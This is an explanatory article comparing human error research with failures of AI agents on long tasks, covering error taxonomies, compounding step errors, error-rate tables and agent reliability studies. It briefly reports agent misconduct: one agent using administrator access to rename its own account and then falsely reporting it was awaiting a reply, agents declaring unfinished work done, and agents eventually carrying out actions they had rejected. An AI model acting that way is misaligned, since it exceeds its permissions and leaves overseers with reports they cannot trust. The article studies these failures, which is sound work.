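# Human error research compared with AI agent failures on long tasks

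## What is being compared, and with what evidence

Human error research is the study of how people make mistakes in work they know how to do, such as flying an aircraft, running a reactor or giving drugs on a hospital ward. It grew out of the Second World War, when psychologists working with the US air forces found that many "pilot errors" came from cockpit controls that looked and felt alike. In 1948 Norman Mackworth published experiments on how well observers keep spotting rare signals during a long watch. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, operator error became a regular topic in reactor safety.

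AI agents are much newer. An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by calling tools (a web browser, a command line, a company's chat) and reading the results. Agents now attempt jobs that take a skilled person hours or days, and some of their failures resemble human ones. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, mentions agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a job done when it is half finished, or drift from the goal. The remedies developed for human error over eighty years may be worth applying to agents if these failures have the same causes as human ones, but some of those remedies will do nothing if the resemblance is only superficial.

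### Error, slip, lapse, mistake, violation

A human error is a planned sequence of actions that fails to reach its intended result for some reason other than chance. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason sorts errors by what the person intended and whether the actions went as planned. Suppose a man looks after a neighbour's cat for two weeks. The neighbour has left a note asking him to crush one tablet from the white box into the cat's food every evening, then tick the chart.

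- A slip is a correct plan carried out wrongly. He means to open the white box and opens the vitamins beside it.
- A lapse is a correct plan that fails because a step or an intention drops out of memory. On Tuesday the phone rings while he is opening the tin, and the cat eats without its tablet.
- A mistake is an action carried out as planned, where the plan is wrong. On Wednesday he gives two tablets to make up for Tuesday, which with this drug is dangerous.
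- A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. He finds the chart a nuisance and fills in the whole week on Sunday.

Violations are rarely malicious. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, they usually come from wanting to get the job done efficiently. Investigators also can't infer much about an error from the size of the disaster it started. Reason compares switching on the kettle instead of the toaster with operating a reactor control incorrectly. The psychology can be the same, and the surroundings determine the consequences.

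Definitions of error vary between fields. HSE calls an error "an action or decision which was not intended", which fits the vitamins better than the double dose, since the man intended the latter. Medicine mostly uses a wording that the US Institute of Medicine adapted from Reason. According to *What do family physicians consider an error?*, that wording includes failures of both execution and planning. Error counts from different fields may therefore cover different things.

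### How an agent works on a long task

The language model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces more text, and it keeps no memory between calls. The scaffold, which many authors call the harness, is the software that lets the model work on a task. It sends the model the task, a description of the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model typically replies with some reasoning and a request, such as "open this file". The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back. Each pass round this loop is a step, and a run is one complete attempt at the task. A run ends when the model declares the task finished, the time or money budget runs out, or something crashes. Chen and colleagues report that the same model can finish measurably longer tasks with a better scaffold.

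A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long run exceeds it. Trouble can start before the window fills, because models use material in the middle of a long text less reliably than material near either end. When the window fills, many scaffolds use compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary. The summary is written before it is clear which details later steps will need. Chen and colleagues describe work in which generic summaries dropped such details, and other work in which compaction silently erased safety rules from the start of the run. A rule that has not come up for hours can seem unnecessary when the summary is written.

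*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

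An investigator could call the renaming a mistake, the misdirected message a slip, and the use of administrator powers outside the task a violation, but all of these labels assume an intention. The first question in Reason's scheme is whether the person had a prior intention to act, and an investigator can at least ask a person that. With an agent, the investigator has the text the model wrote while working, and it is unclear how well that text reflects what caused the action.

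### From steps to tasks

The reliability of a step is the chance that one action goes right. The reliability of a task is the chance that the whole job comes out right, and it can be far lower. If a task needs N steps, each step goes right with probability p, and the steps are independent of each other, then

P(every step right) = p^N.

A man who gives a tablet each evening, and does so correctly 99% of the time, has about an 87% chance of getting through fourteen evenings without an error. Over 100 steps, the chance of making no errors falls to about 37%. Wang and colleagues calculate that at 99% per step, it drops below one half at step 69.

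Agents do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, and the usual explanation is that errors compound. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) states that even a small error rate per step makes failure nearly certain as steps accumulate. As this would predict, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of published failures, reports that agents get the large majority of individual tool calls right but still frequently fail the whole task.

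This calculation leaves out repair, as when the man counts the tablets on Sunday, finds one too many, and rings the vet. If people or agents catch and undo nine errors in ten before they matter, a step that is 99% reliable is effectively 99.9% reliable, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Wang and colleagues make the same point with a small model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or lost for good. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. With no repair, about a tenth of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten survive. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but the error rate is the same in both cases, so the difference in survival comes from repair.

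The sum also wrongly assumes that steps are independent. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* that in software engineering runs, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time right after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. In runs where agents operated a computer, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. Errors may cause further errors, or they may cluster in hard tasks and hard stretches of a task, where the next step would have gone wrong anyway. Figures of this kind cannot distinguish between these explanations.

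Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested this calculation directly in *APIFlow-Bench*. They work at Postman, which makes tools for APIs, the interfaces programs use to send requests to one another. They measured how often 19 models completed single subtasks, multiplied those rates to predict success on chains of 20, and then ran the chains. The predicted success rate was 41%, but the models achieved 74%. Some of that gap is an artefact, because the grader for a chain does not recheck every intermediate subtask. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlation, since a model that does well early in a job tends to do well later too. Chen and colleagues call independent compounding a useful null model, a baseline to compare results against, and that seems the right way to treat the 37%.

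Present evidence suggests that agents often don't repair their errors. Rahman and colleagues had language models judge the runs, and in 69.5% of those that contained a first mistake, the agent never recovered to solve the task. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the end, and agents acted on it in only 7. The second result needs care because a sample of failures leaves out every run in which an agent noticed and corrected its error.

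Wan and colleagues gave each model every task five times. The models scored between 85% and 92% when a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, but between 42% and 86% when all five attempts had to succeed. The looser count is closer to a measure of a model's best performance. Human error rates, which divide errors by opportunities for error, describe typical performance, so a comparison with them should use the agent's rate over repeated attempts, not its best attempt.

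### The case for comparing, and the case against

AI agents work in workflows designed for people, where they pick up tickets, edit shared files, follow written procedures and wait for approval. Developers train the underlying models on text that people wrote, so the models may pick up human habits of reasoning, including bad ones. To guard against agents' errors, companies also tend to use safeguards designed for people, such as a second reviewer, a checklist, or a sign-off before any irreversible action.

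In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, a short ideas paper for the multi-agent systems conference AAMAS, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) point out that industry has long had ways to keep critical systems safe with independent, creative people in them. They ask which of these methods carry over to AI agents. They take the "dirty dozen", a standard list of twelve causes of human error, and find an agent counterpart for each. Lack of resources becomes lack of access to the right API, fatigue becomes a task that needs more context than the model can process, and pressure becomes an agent that puts speed ahead of accuracy. As in the human field, they advise treating error as unavoidable but manageable, and working on the system around the agent (its role, its interfaces and the checks on its output) as much as on the agent.

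The pairs vary in quality. A worker without the right tool is in much the same position as an agent without the right API. Tiredness and a crowded context window both cause forgetting but have little else in common. A nurse recovers by sleeping, whereas a scaffold can clear a context window instantly, usually losing some detail. Applying shift-length limits to agents would therefore restrict the wrong quantity. The paper offers no data on which of the twelve pairs are valid, so it is best read as a list of hypotheses.

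Objections to comparing human errors with agent failures start from the fact that agents do not tire and have no body. People detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch, but an agent's model is ordinarily the same at step 500 as at step 1, so any decline must come from the text it receives or the state of its environment. An agent has no hand that could land on the neighbouring lever, so a wrong tool call that resembles a slip needs another explanation.

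Two nurses who check the same dose differ in training, mood and what they have just been doing, but two instances of one model have identical parameters and may well share blind spots. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which three different monitoring models did 2.4 times as well as three copies of the same one.

Memory also differs, since a person keeps the gist of a job for years and loses the details gradually, while an agent has the exact words until compaction and afterwards only what the summary kept. Bellay and colleagues add that an agent reads its own output back as input, so an agent that has correctly rejected a forbidden action may rephrase it several times and end up carrying it out.

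Human error data also stays relevant longer than agent error data. Mackworth's subjects were much like today's radar operators, but the length of task that models can complete has grown roughly exponentially across recent generations. By the time an agent error rate is published, it may describe a system that nobody runs any more.

These objections apply most strongly to explanations borrowed from human error research. Safeguards that work whatever the cause of an error are safer to borrow. For example, counting the remaining tablets reveals a missed dose whether a person forgot it or an AI agent left it out of a summary.

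### What each kind of evidence can show

Knowledge about human error comes from eight or so kinds of study, and each is blind to something.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Which kinds of error to expect under which conditions | How often any of them happens |
| Error-rate tables | How often people err on a defined action, such as reading a gauge | Whether the rate holds for another task, crew or display |
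| Timed tasks | How success falls as the work gets longer | Why it falls |
| Laboratory experiments | That a particular condition causes more errors or fewer | Whether the effect survives in experienced staff doing real work |
| Simulator studies | How trained crews handle emergencies too rare to wait for | How the same crews behave when they do not expect a test |
| Field observation | What people actually do, including the errors they catch themselves | How often rare errors occur, or what caused them |
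| Trials | Whether a safeguard reduces errors or harm in ordinary use | Which part of the safeguard did the work |
| Incident reports | How several failures combined into one accident | How often the same combination passed without harm |

Reason describes a trade-off among the records that industries keep. Small excursions past a safe limit are plentiful and easy to log but explain very little, while accidents are investigated at length but are few. HSE warns about the rate tables in particular, listing as a common pitfall risk assessments that give a precise probability of human failure, usually a very low one, without documenting the assumptions or data behind it.

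Agents are in some ways easier to study than people. The scaffold can log every step, and a researcher can rerun the same model on the same task from the same point as often as the budget allows, which no one can do with a pilot. Wan and colleagues published the transcripts of 44,362 runs. But most of this evidence comes from sandboxes. In 92 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analyzed, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the runs provide almost no evidence about damage that an agent cannot undo. Researchers also leave much of the transcript reading to language models. Wang and colleagues used one to label the runs, and no person checked its labels. In the 88 runs where a person had already marked the decisive error, the model placed the origin of the failure within one step of that mark 59% of the time.

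## Theories that sort errors into slips, lapses and mistakes

The labels slip, lapse and mistake come from theories of how the mind controls action, and whether they suit AI agents depends on what those theories assume.

### Slips and the control of skilled action

In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the psychologist Donald Norman examined about 1,000 recorded incidents, some 200 of them from his own collection, and asked what kind of control system would make such errors. He proposed one built on schemas, organized units of memory that can each run a piece of behaviour. An intention such as driving home activates a high-level schema, which activates lower ones for braking, steering and following the route. Each lower schema starts when the surroundings match its conditions well enough, and the more active it is, the looser the match can be. A skilled person therefore specifies only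 the high-level schema, and the rest run with little attention.

If the driver wants to stop at the fish shop, and the way there differs from his route home by only one turn, he has to keep a temporary schema active until he reaches that turn. If the schema fades, the practised route takes over and he drives home without stopping. Norman calls this a capture error. In a mode error, a person misreads the situation and does what would have been right in another one, such as typing text into an editor that is waiting for commands. In a description error, the intention is too vague, and the person puts the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup of the same width. An intention can also fade while the action continues, as when someone opens the refrigerator and can't remember why.

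These categories overlap, as Norman acknowledges. A man who picks up his office phone and shouts "Come in" may have misread the situation or acted out of habit. The collection contains only slips that somebody noticed. When a person forgets both the action and the intention, almost nothing is left to reveal the error.

### Three levels, and how people move between them

Norman set aside errors in choosing a goal or solving a problem. In 1983 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen included them by distinguishing three levels of performance, which are summarized in De Montfort University's teaching notes *Types of Error*. At the skill-based level, people run well-learned procedures automatically. At the rule-based level, they recognize a situation and apply a stored rule for it. At the knowledge-based level, no stored rule fits, so they must work out what is happening, set a goal and make a plan.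 The same task can be at different levels for different people. Changing gear, for example, is knowledge-based in a first driving lesson and skill-based a year later.

Reason joined the two accounts in 1990 in his generic error-modelling system (GEMS). It keeps slips and lapses at the skill-based level and divides mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. It also describes how people move between levels. The man looking after his neighbour's cat fills the bowl by routine, with an occasional check. One evening the bowl is still full from the day before, so he looks for a rule, remembers that cats get bored, and opens a different flavour. If the cat eats, he goes back to routine. If it doesn't, he tries other rules, and when he runs out he starts to reason about the cat, the drug and whether the vet is open. People much prefer matching a familiar pattern to working something out, so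 they tend to reach the knowledge-based level late.

At the skill-based level, the man looking after the cat may let it out afterwards from habit, as he does his own, although this one lives indoors. He may also lose his place, as he did on Tuesday when the phone rang and he resumed one step too far on, leaving out the tablet. Both errors happen because he doesn't check his progress at the moment it matters. At the rule-based level, he may misapply a good rule by offering a new flavour, which usually tempts a cat, when this one has stopped eating because the drug is making it ill. He may also follow a bad rule, as he did when he doubled Wednesday's dose. At the knowledge-based level, he has an incomplete picture and can attend to only part of it. He shows confirmation bias when he decides that the cat dislikes the kitchen, counts each bite it takes in the hall as proof, and ignores that it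 is drinking twice as much as usual.

In Reason's model, slips happen before a person notices a problem, while mistakes happen when the person is trying to solve one. Comparing counts of the two can mislead because most of a working day is routine, so slips can outnumber mistakes even if a person is far more likely to go wrong when reasoning about something new.

### Four errors in an agent's run

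In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had annotators with software experience mark the errors in 148 agent runs. Four of the annotations they print appear to come from one run, in which an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, was trying to fix a problem in a code repository. The agent wrote short Python programs and had a library that converts a repository into text, including a tree of its files. The researchers' instructions limited how much it could print, partly to draw out errors.

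According to one annotation, the agent printed the library's entire output although its instructions set a limit of 500 characters. This was a lapse if the agent forgot the limit, a mistake if it expected the output to be short, and a violation if it read the limit and disregarded it. The limit was presumably still in the text the model received at that step, so "forgot" can only mean that the limit had too little influence on what the model wrote.

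The agent also tried to list the first 20 entries of the file tree, but it printed the heading "Directory structure:" with one character on each line. The tree was a single string of text, and Python loops through a string character by character. Printing the first 20 items on separate lines is a sound rule for a list, but the agent applied it to a string. This error fits well into Reason's scheme as a good rule misapplied. The scheme suggests making the sign that the rule doesn't fit harder to miss. For an agent, that could mean checking the type of the returned data before looping over it.

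In the same step, the agent's code searched the tree for file names containing "parser", but it checked one character at a time. The search could therefore only come back empty, as if the repository had no such files. The annotators recorded an error here too. In Reason's terms, the two errors are one mistake with two consequences, so anyone counting errors per run has to decide whether to count one or two.

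In the fourth error, the agent wrote that the tree did not seem to contain file paths as it had expected, but it did not investigate further. The annotators rated this error's impact high, above the other three. The error looks like a move from the rule-based to the knowledge-based level, because the agent noticed that a familiar method had failed and settled on the first explanation it came to.

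That reading assumes that the levels differ, and it is not clear that they do for an agent. A person who puts the lid on the wrong cup was thinking about something else. The model produced its code and its reasoning by the same process, piece by piece, and had no other activity to distract it. The closest equivalent to a change of level is that many models can answer either directly or after written reasoning. Models may also have something like habit, since patterns common in their training text probably come more easily than rare ones, and this could produce errors that look like capture. But people prevent capture by bringing their attention back at the critical moment, and it is unclear what that would mean for a model.

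The scheme also requires an intention. In what looks like a different run, an agent wrote that it would now call its search assistant with a detailed task, then ran code that only printed the task. Norman's collection includes a similar human error, in which someone thinks of asking a colleague to make more coffee and later complains that there isn't any. The person can report having that thought, but an agent's written sentence is weaker evidence of an intention. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a planted cue can sway a model's answer without appearing in its explanation.

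### Agent taxonomies sort by place

Most researchers who classify agent failures avoid this problem by recording where in the process a failure appears. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied systems of several agents working together. They coded 150 runs by hand and identified 14 failure modes, which they named MAST, before labelling 1,642 runs. Their coders agreed with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The modes fall into three groups: how the task was specified, how the agents coordinated, and how they verified the result. The mode nearest to a slip, a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, made up 13.2% of the failures.

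Deshpande and colleagues found 841 errors in 148 runs, between five and six per run, and sorted them into reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution. The last group includes rate limits and failed logins, which are hardly the agent's errors. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) therefore separates infrastructure faults from faults in the agent's reasoning. Other schemes sort errors by the agent's components. The AgentErrorTaxonomy, from *AgentDebug*, divides failures into memory, reflection, planning, action and system-level classes. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, sort ten failure modes into reasoning, control flow and action. *Beyond the Leaderboard* pooled more than sixty named categories from 27 papers, and most of the resulting clusters matched stages in the path from reasoning to action.

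These labels don't identify the cause of a failure. An agent that stops too early may have lost track of a remaining subtask, which Reason would call a lapse, or may wrongly believe that it has finished, which he would call a mistake. Both count as "premature termination". *TRACE* comes closer to identifying causes because it ties failures to skills such as tracking the state of a task and self-correction. But if the failure is the only evidence that an agent lacks a skill, naming the skill explains little.

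Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, label each error by the stage of work and the type of fault. They ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 465 research questions, each model in two scaffolds, for a total of 2,790 runs. Language models proposed errors and human experts checked them. The experts found at least one harmful error in 67.7% of the runs, and 36.9% of the successful runs also contained errors. Gaps in evidence were the most common of the 18 faults, but runs with rarer faults, such as missed checks and anchoring (committing to an early candidate answer and treating it as settled in later steps), were more likely to fail. Anchoring is a term from psychology, and the agents' error resembles the human one. The mechanism may differ, though, since the early answer stays in the text that the model reads at every later step.

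An error type can also be common in runs that succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents doing investigations and counted the runs in which an agent approved a wrong result. With Gemini 3 Flash, this happened in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%.

Collections of human errors and agent errors also count different things. Norman included slips that people caught in the act. *Aegis* (2025), which classified 142 failed runs, leaves out errors that the agent corrected and that did not affect the outcome, and Wang, Feng and colleagues leave out recovered mistakes. Agents may therefore make many small, quickly repaired errors that these counts miss.

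### Stating a rule and deciding against it

To tell an agent's slips from its mistakes, researchers need a task where they can compare its stated rule, its stated decision and its action. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) used poker. Before acting, the agent had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the share of the resulting pot it must pay to stay in), a rule, and its decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than five percentage points above them, and otherwise call (match the bet). In this task, an action that contradicts the stated decision is the closest thing to a slip.

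Such contradictions were rare, at 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. The DeepSeek figure covers only the 62% of its responses that included a decision line. When Wang inferred the decision by searching free text for phrases such as "should raise", the apparent rates for Haiku and Gemini were 26.4% and 22.0%, because models often mention options they go on to reject. Careful readers should do better than a phrase search, but the gap is a reason for caution about mismatch labels taken from free text, including MAST's 13.2%.

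The models more often went wrong between the rule and the decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning against pot odds of 16.7% and copied out the rule, which told it to raise. It called instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Wang tested two models for this kind of error:

| Model | Wrong decisions analyzed | Share that broke the agent's own stated rule | Such breaks as a share of all decisions analyzed |
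|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 653 | 33.4% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 466 | 8.4% | 3.1% |

The remaining errors came from poor estimates of the chance of winning and from close calls.

Haiku's departures from the rule are hard to see as slips, because 217 of the 218 were on the cautious side, whereas random failures of execution would have gone both ways. Ignorance of the rule doesn't explain them either, since the agent had just written it out. Adding an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. In Reason's scheme, the departures fit best as rule-based mistakes, in which a strong general rule (be careful with weak-looking hands) overrides the specific one. But the agent had the specific rule in front of it, and ignoring such a rule might count as a violation in a person. Choosing between the two labels would require knowing what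 the agent intended.

The low slip rates may not hold on long tasks. In this test, the decision and the action appeared close together in a single response, so a model only had to repeat itself to be consistent. In a long run, hundreds of steps can separate a plan from the action that should carry it out. Wang also points out that asking for labelled lines may change how a model plays.

### What a classification can explain

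A classification of errors is useful when errors in the same class respond to the same remedy. The division of human errors into slips and mistakes often meets this standard. Training can replace a bad rule, but it does little to prevent slips, because people who make them already know the task. A better layout of controls helps more. Agent failures need such distinctions too. *ProbeAgent* (2026) points out that the same failed outcome can have different causes that need different fixes. For example, a file may be missing because a write failed or because of some other fault.

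Investigators of human error often have too little evidence. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) argues that errors of planning and memory leave few traces in a finished spreadsheet, so people who inspect only the spreadsheet probably miss many or most errors. An agent's log also records the steps, which makes it easier to find where a run went wrong than why. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators marked failed runs using four categories derived from MAST. All three picked exactly the same step 73.9% of the time, but their agreement on the main category of failure had a kappa of only 0.62. Language models do much worse at the same kind of task. GPT-5.1, the best model that Bi and colleagues tried without a special framework, was right 18.15% of the time.

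Psychological categories can still suggest what to test. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses them as hypotheses, without implying that agents have human-like minds. Testing such a hypothesis requires changing one condition and running the agent again, as Wang did by telling Haiku to apply its rule mechanically.

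## Tables of human error rates, and whether agents could have them

Engineers who assess the safety of a nuclear plant need to know how often each kind of human error happens. They estimate the chance of an accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies with the error rates of the people who operate them. Human reliability analysis is the practice of estimating the chance that a person will get a defined task wrong, which is called the human error probability. If operators misread a gauge three times in 1,000 readings, the probability is 0.003. Railways, hospitals and chemical plants also use this approach, but the best-known method comes from nuclear power.

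### Building a task up from its steps

That method is THERP, the technique for human error-rate prediction. Alan Swain developed it over many years at Sandia Laboratories for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1983 he and Henry Guttmann published the final version of their *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst using THERP splits a job into steps and lists the possible errors at each one, such as skipping the step, choosing the wrong control or acting too early. The analyst looks up a probability for each error in the handbook's tables, adjusts it for the conditions, and draws an event tree, a diagram that branches into success and failure at each step. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along each path that ends in failure and adds the results to get the probability that the task fails.

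Suppose an operator has to close a valve after a pump test. Say the operator has a 0.003 chance of skipping that line of the procedure, a 0.003 chance of turning the neighbouring valve, and a 0.001 chance of leaving the correct valve partly open.

- The operator skips the line: 0.003
- The operator reads the line but turns the wrong valve: 0.997 × 0.003 = 0.00299
- The operator finds the right valve but leaves it partly open: 0.997 × 0.997 × 0.001 = 0.00099

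These add up to about 0.007, or one failure in 143 attempts. THERP also accounts for recovery. If a flow meter in the control room shows that water is still moving, and the operators overlook it one time in ten, the chance that the valve stays open falls to 0.0007. Halving all three error rates would have reduced it only to about 0.0035. A colleague who checks the valve could also catch the error, but the checker's errors are not independent of the operator's, so THERP has separate equations for this.

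Wan and colleagues tested the simplest version of this calculation, without recovery or dependence, on agents, and its prediction was too low.

Analysts usually give each probability an error factor to show how uncertain it is. They divide the probability by this factor to get a lower bound and multiply by it to get an upper bound. In one THERP analysis of workers connecting emergency ventilation to a waste tank after an earthquake, the chance of a wrong diagnosis was 0.0006 with an error factor of 30, so the plausible range was 0.00002 to 0.018.

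### Adjusting a rate for conditions

Time pressure, poor displays and lack of training all make errors more likely. Human reliability analysts call such conditions performance-shaping factors, and methods differ mainly in how they handle them. HEART, the human error assessment and reduction technique, which J. C. Williams introduced in the mid-1980s, does so with a single formula:

P(error) = nominal rate × the product, over all conditions, of [(effect − 1) × proportion + 1]

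The nominal rate is the error rate for a general type of task done under good conditions. The effect is the largest factor by which a condition could multiply that rate, and the proportion is the analyst's judgment, from 0 to 1, of how far the condition applies in this case. A condition that doesn't apply has a proportion of 0 and multiplies the rate by 1.

In a standard teaching example, an operator has to isolate a bypass route in a plant. The nominal error rate for this type of task, returning a system to a set state by following a procedure, is 0.003. But the operator is new to the job, the method conflicts with what he has learned, and the plant is under threat of closure.

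| Condition | Largest effect | Proportion | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Method opposite to the familiar one | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Misjudged risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Conflicting objectives | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 |

Together the multipliers come to about 90, which raises the estimate from 0.003 to 0.27. The table also shows what to fix first, because switching to a method the operator knows would lower the estimate to about 0.045.

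The estimate depends heavily on the proportions. If a second analyst halved each one, the estimate would be 0.055, about a fifth of the first. The formula also multiplies the conditions as if they were independent, although an inexperienced operator is surely more likely to misjudge the risk.

SPAR-H, a simpler method from Idaho National Laboratory, has only two starting error rates. A reference page titled *SPAR-H* lists 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do about it) and 0.001 for action (carrying out a known procedure). The tenfold gap matches the usual view that people make more mistakes when they reason than when they follow a routine. The analyst then multiplies the starting rate by values for eight factors, including available time, stress, complexity and fitness for duty. According to Boring and Blackman, most factors have values for normal, degraded and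 severely degraded performance, and some also have values for better than normal performance. If stress and complexity each doubled the chance of a wrong diagnosis, the estimate would be 0.04.

### Where the numbers came from

Many of these numbers are estimates, not measurements. Swain (1978), in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, described the handbook's contents as "derived" data that built on the human error analyses in WASH-1400, a large reactor safety study. The final handbook calls them "estimated human error probabilities". Swain and Guttmann combined plant records with expert judgment, and the two are hard to separate in a finished table. HEART relies on judgment for both the nominal rate and the proportions, and Williams never fully released the data behind the multipliers.

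Errors are hard to count directly because most of the ones that matter are rare. An error with a probability of 0.001 might not appear in several hundred attempts, and operators seldom face a real emergency. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgment among the field's main limitations.

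### Testing the predictions on real crews

For a long time researchers mostly compared these methods with each other. In the 1990s Barry Kirwan compared the predictions of THERP, HEART and a third method with known error rates. He found HEART reasonably accurate, but not clearly better or worse than the other two.

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, was a much larger test, with organizations from ten countries. Teams of analysts predicted how crews would handle defined actions in an emergency, and working crews then performed those actions in a full-scale control room simulator at Halden in Norway. The 14 sets of predictions included versions of THERP and HEART, and SPAR-H as applied by two separate teams. NRC lists nine actions for a ruptured steam generator tube and four for a loss of feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor. An independent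 group then compared the predictions with what the crews did.

The methods did not predict exact error rates well. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a later paper summarizing the results, reports that they underestimated error in one accident scenario and overestimated it in another. It puts the spread among predictions and results at "close to three digits", which seems to mean a factor approaching 1,000. The predictions also depended heavily on the analysts' knowledge and experience, because the methods gave them too little guidance. A follow-up study at a US plant simulator reached largely the same conclusions, according to the NRC.

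A simulator can test only part of what the tables contain. NRC's analysts estimated the crews' error probabilities by starting from a standard neutral assumption about the rate and updating it with each result. Under that method, even if ten crews all succeeded, the average estimate would be 0.5/11, or about 0.045. A test with ten crews can therefore show that one action is much harder than another, but it can't confirm an error rate of 0.001.

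Newer methods cover the crew's thinking in more detail. NRC's IDHEAS-ECA, for example, divides an action into detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating between teams, and assesses how each could fail. It still produces a human error probability, which risk analysts need for their calculations.

### What a table for agents would need

A table of error rates for agents first requires a count of opportunities for error, such as tool calls with several arguments or steps at which a limit set earlier applies. Deshpande and colleagues counted the agents' errors but not their chances to make each kind of error, so the count is not a rate. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that records of AI failures rarely include exposure, meaning the miles, hours or tool calls in which a failure could have happened.

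Pan and colleagues show why this matters with California's records of self-driving car tests. Between December 2017 and November 2019, the cars of four companies dropped out of autonomous mode 479 times. Pan and colleagues used the companies' reported mileage to calculate events per mile, which ranked the companies differently from a simple count. They also used the mileage to check whether each company had improved over time. The decline in events per mile at Cruise and Pony AI held up after they allowed for the uneven scatter in the monthly counts, but Waymo's did not.

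A table also needs a reasonably stable population. Plant operators have similar training and follow similar procedures, but an "agent" is a combination of a model, a scaffold and instructions, and changing any of them may change how often it fails.

Even the meaning of failure is less settled for agents. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this definition does not yet apply to agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and it may meet web pages, tools and requests that nobody listed in advance. Tests can also contain wrong answers. When Rabanser and colleagues compared a customer service test with a version stripped of faulty tasks, the agents looked much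 less overconfident on the cleaned version, partly because the original answer key had marked some correct answers as wrong.

Finally, the table would need performance-shaping factors. For an agent these might include faults in its tools, changes in data formats and the wording of its instructions, all of which Rabanser and colleagues varied.

### The nearest counterpart

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and people typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. In the other set, from τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the rest.

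Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then repeated the tasks with injected tool faults, with changed data formats and with five rewordings of each instruction. They also asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing, and used a language model to check the record of each run for broken rules. From the results they calculated twelve metrics in four groups.

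| Group | What the metrics cover | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether outcomes, kinds of action, order of actions and costs stay the same across five runs | Outcomes often changed; agents used similar actions in varying order |
| Robustness (3) | Success under tool faults, new data formats and reworded instructions, relative to normal success | Close to the maximum for faults and formats; uneven for rewording |
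| Predictability (3) | How well an agent's stated confidence matches its success | Recent models judge their average success better; on GAIA they are no better at telling which tasks they will fail |
| Safety (2) | How often agents break rules, and how serious the violations are | Recent models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

The overall score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

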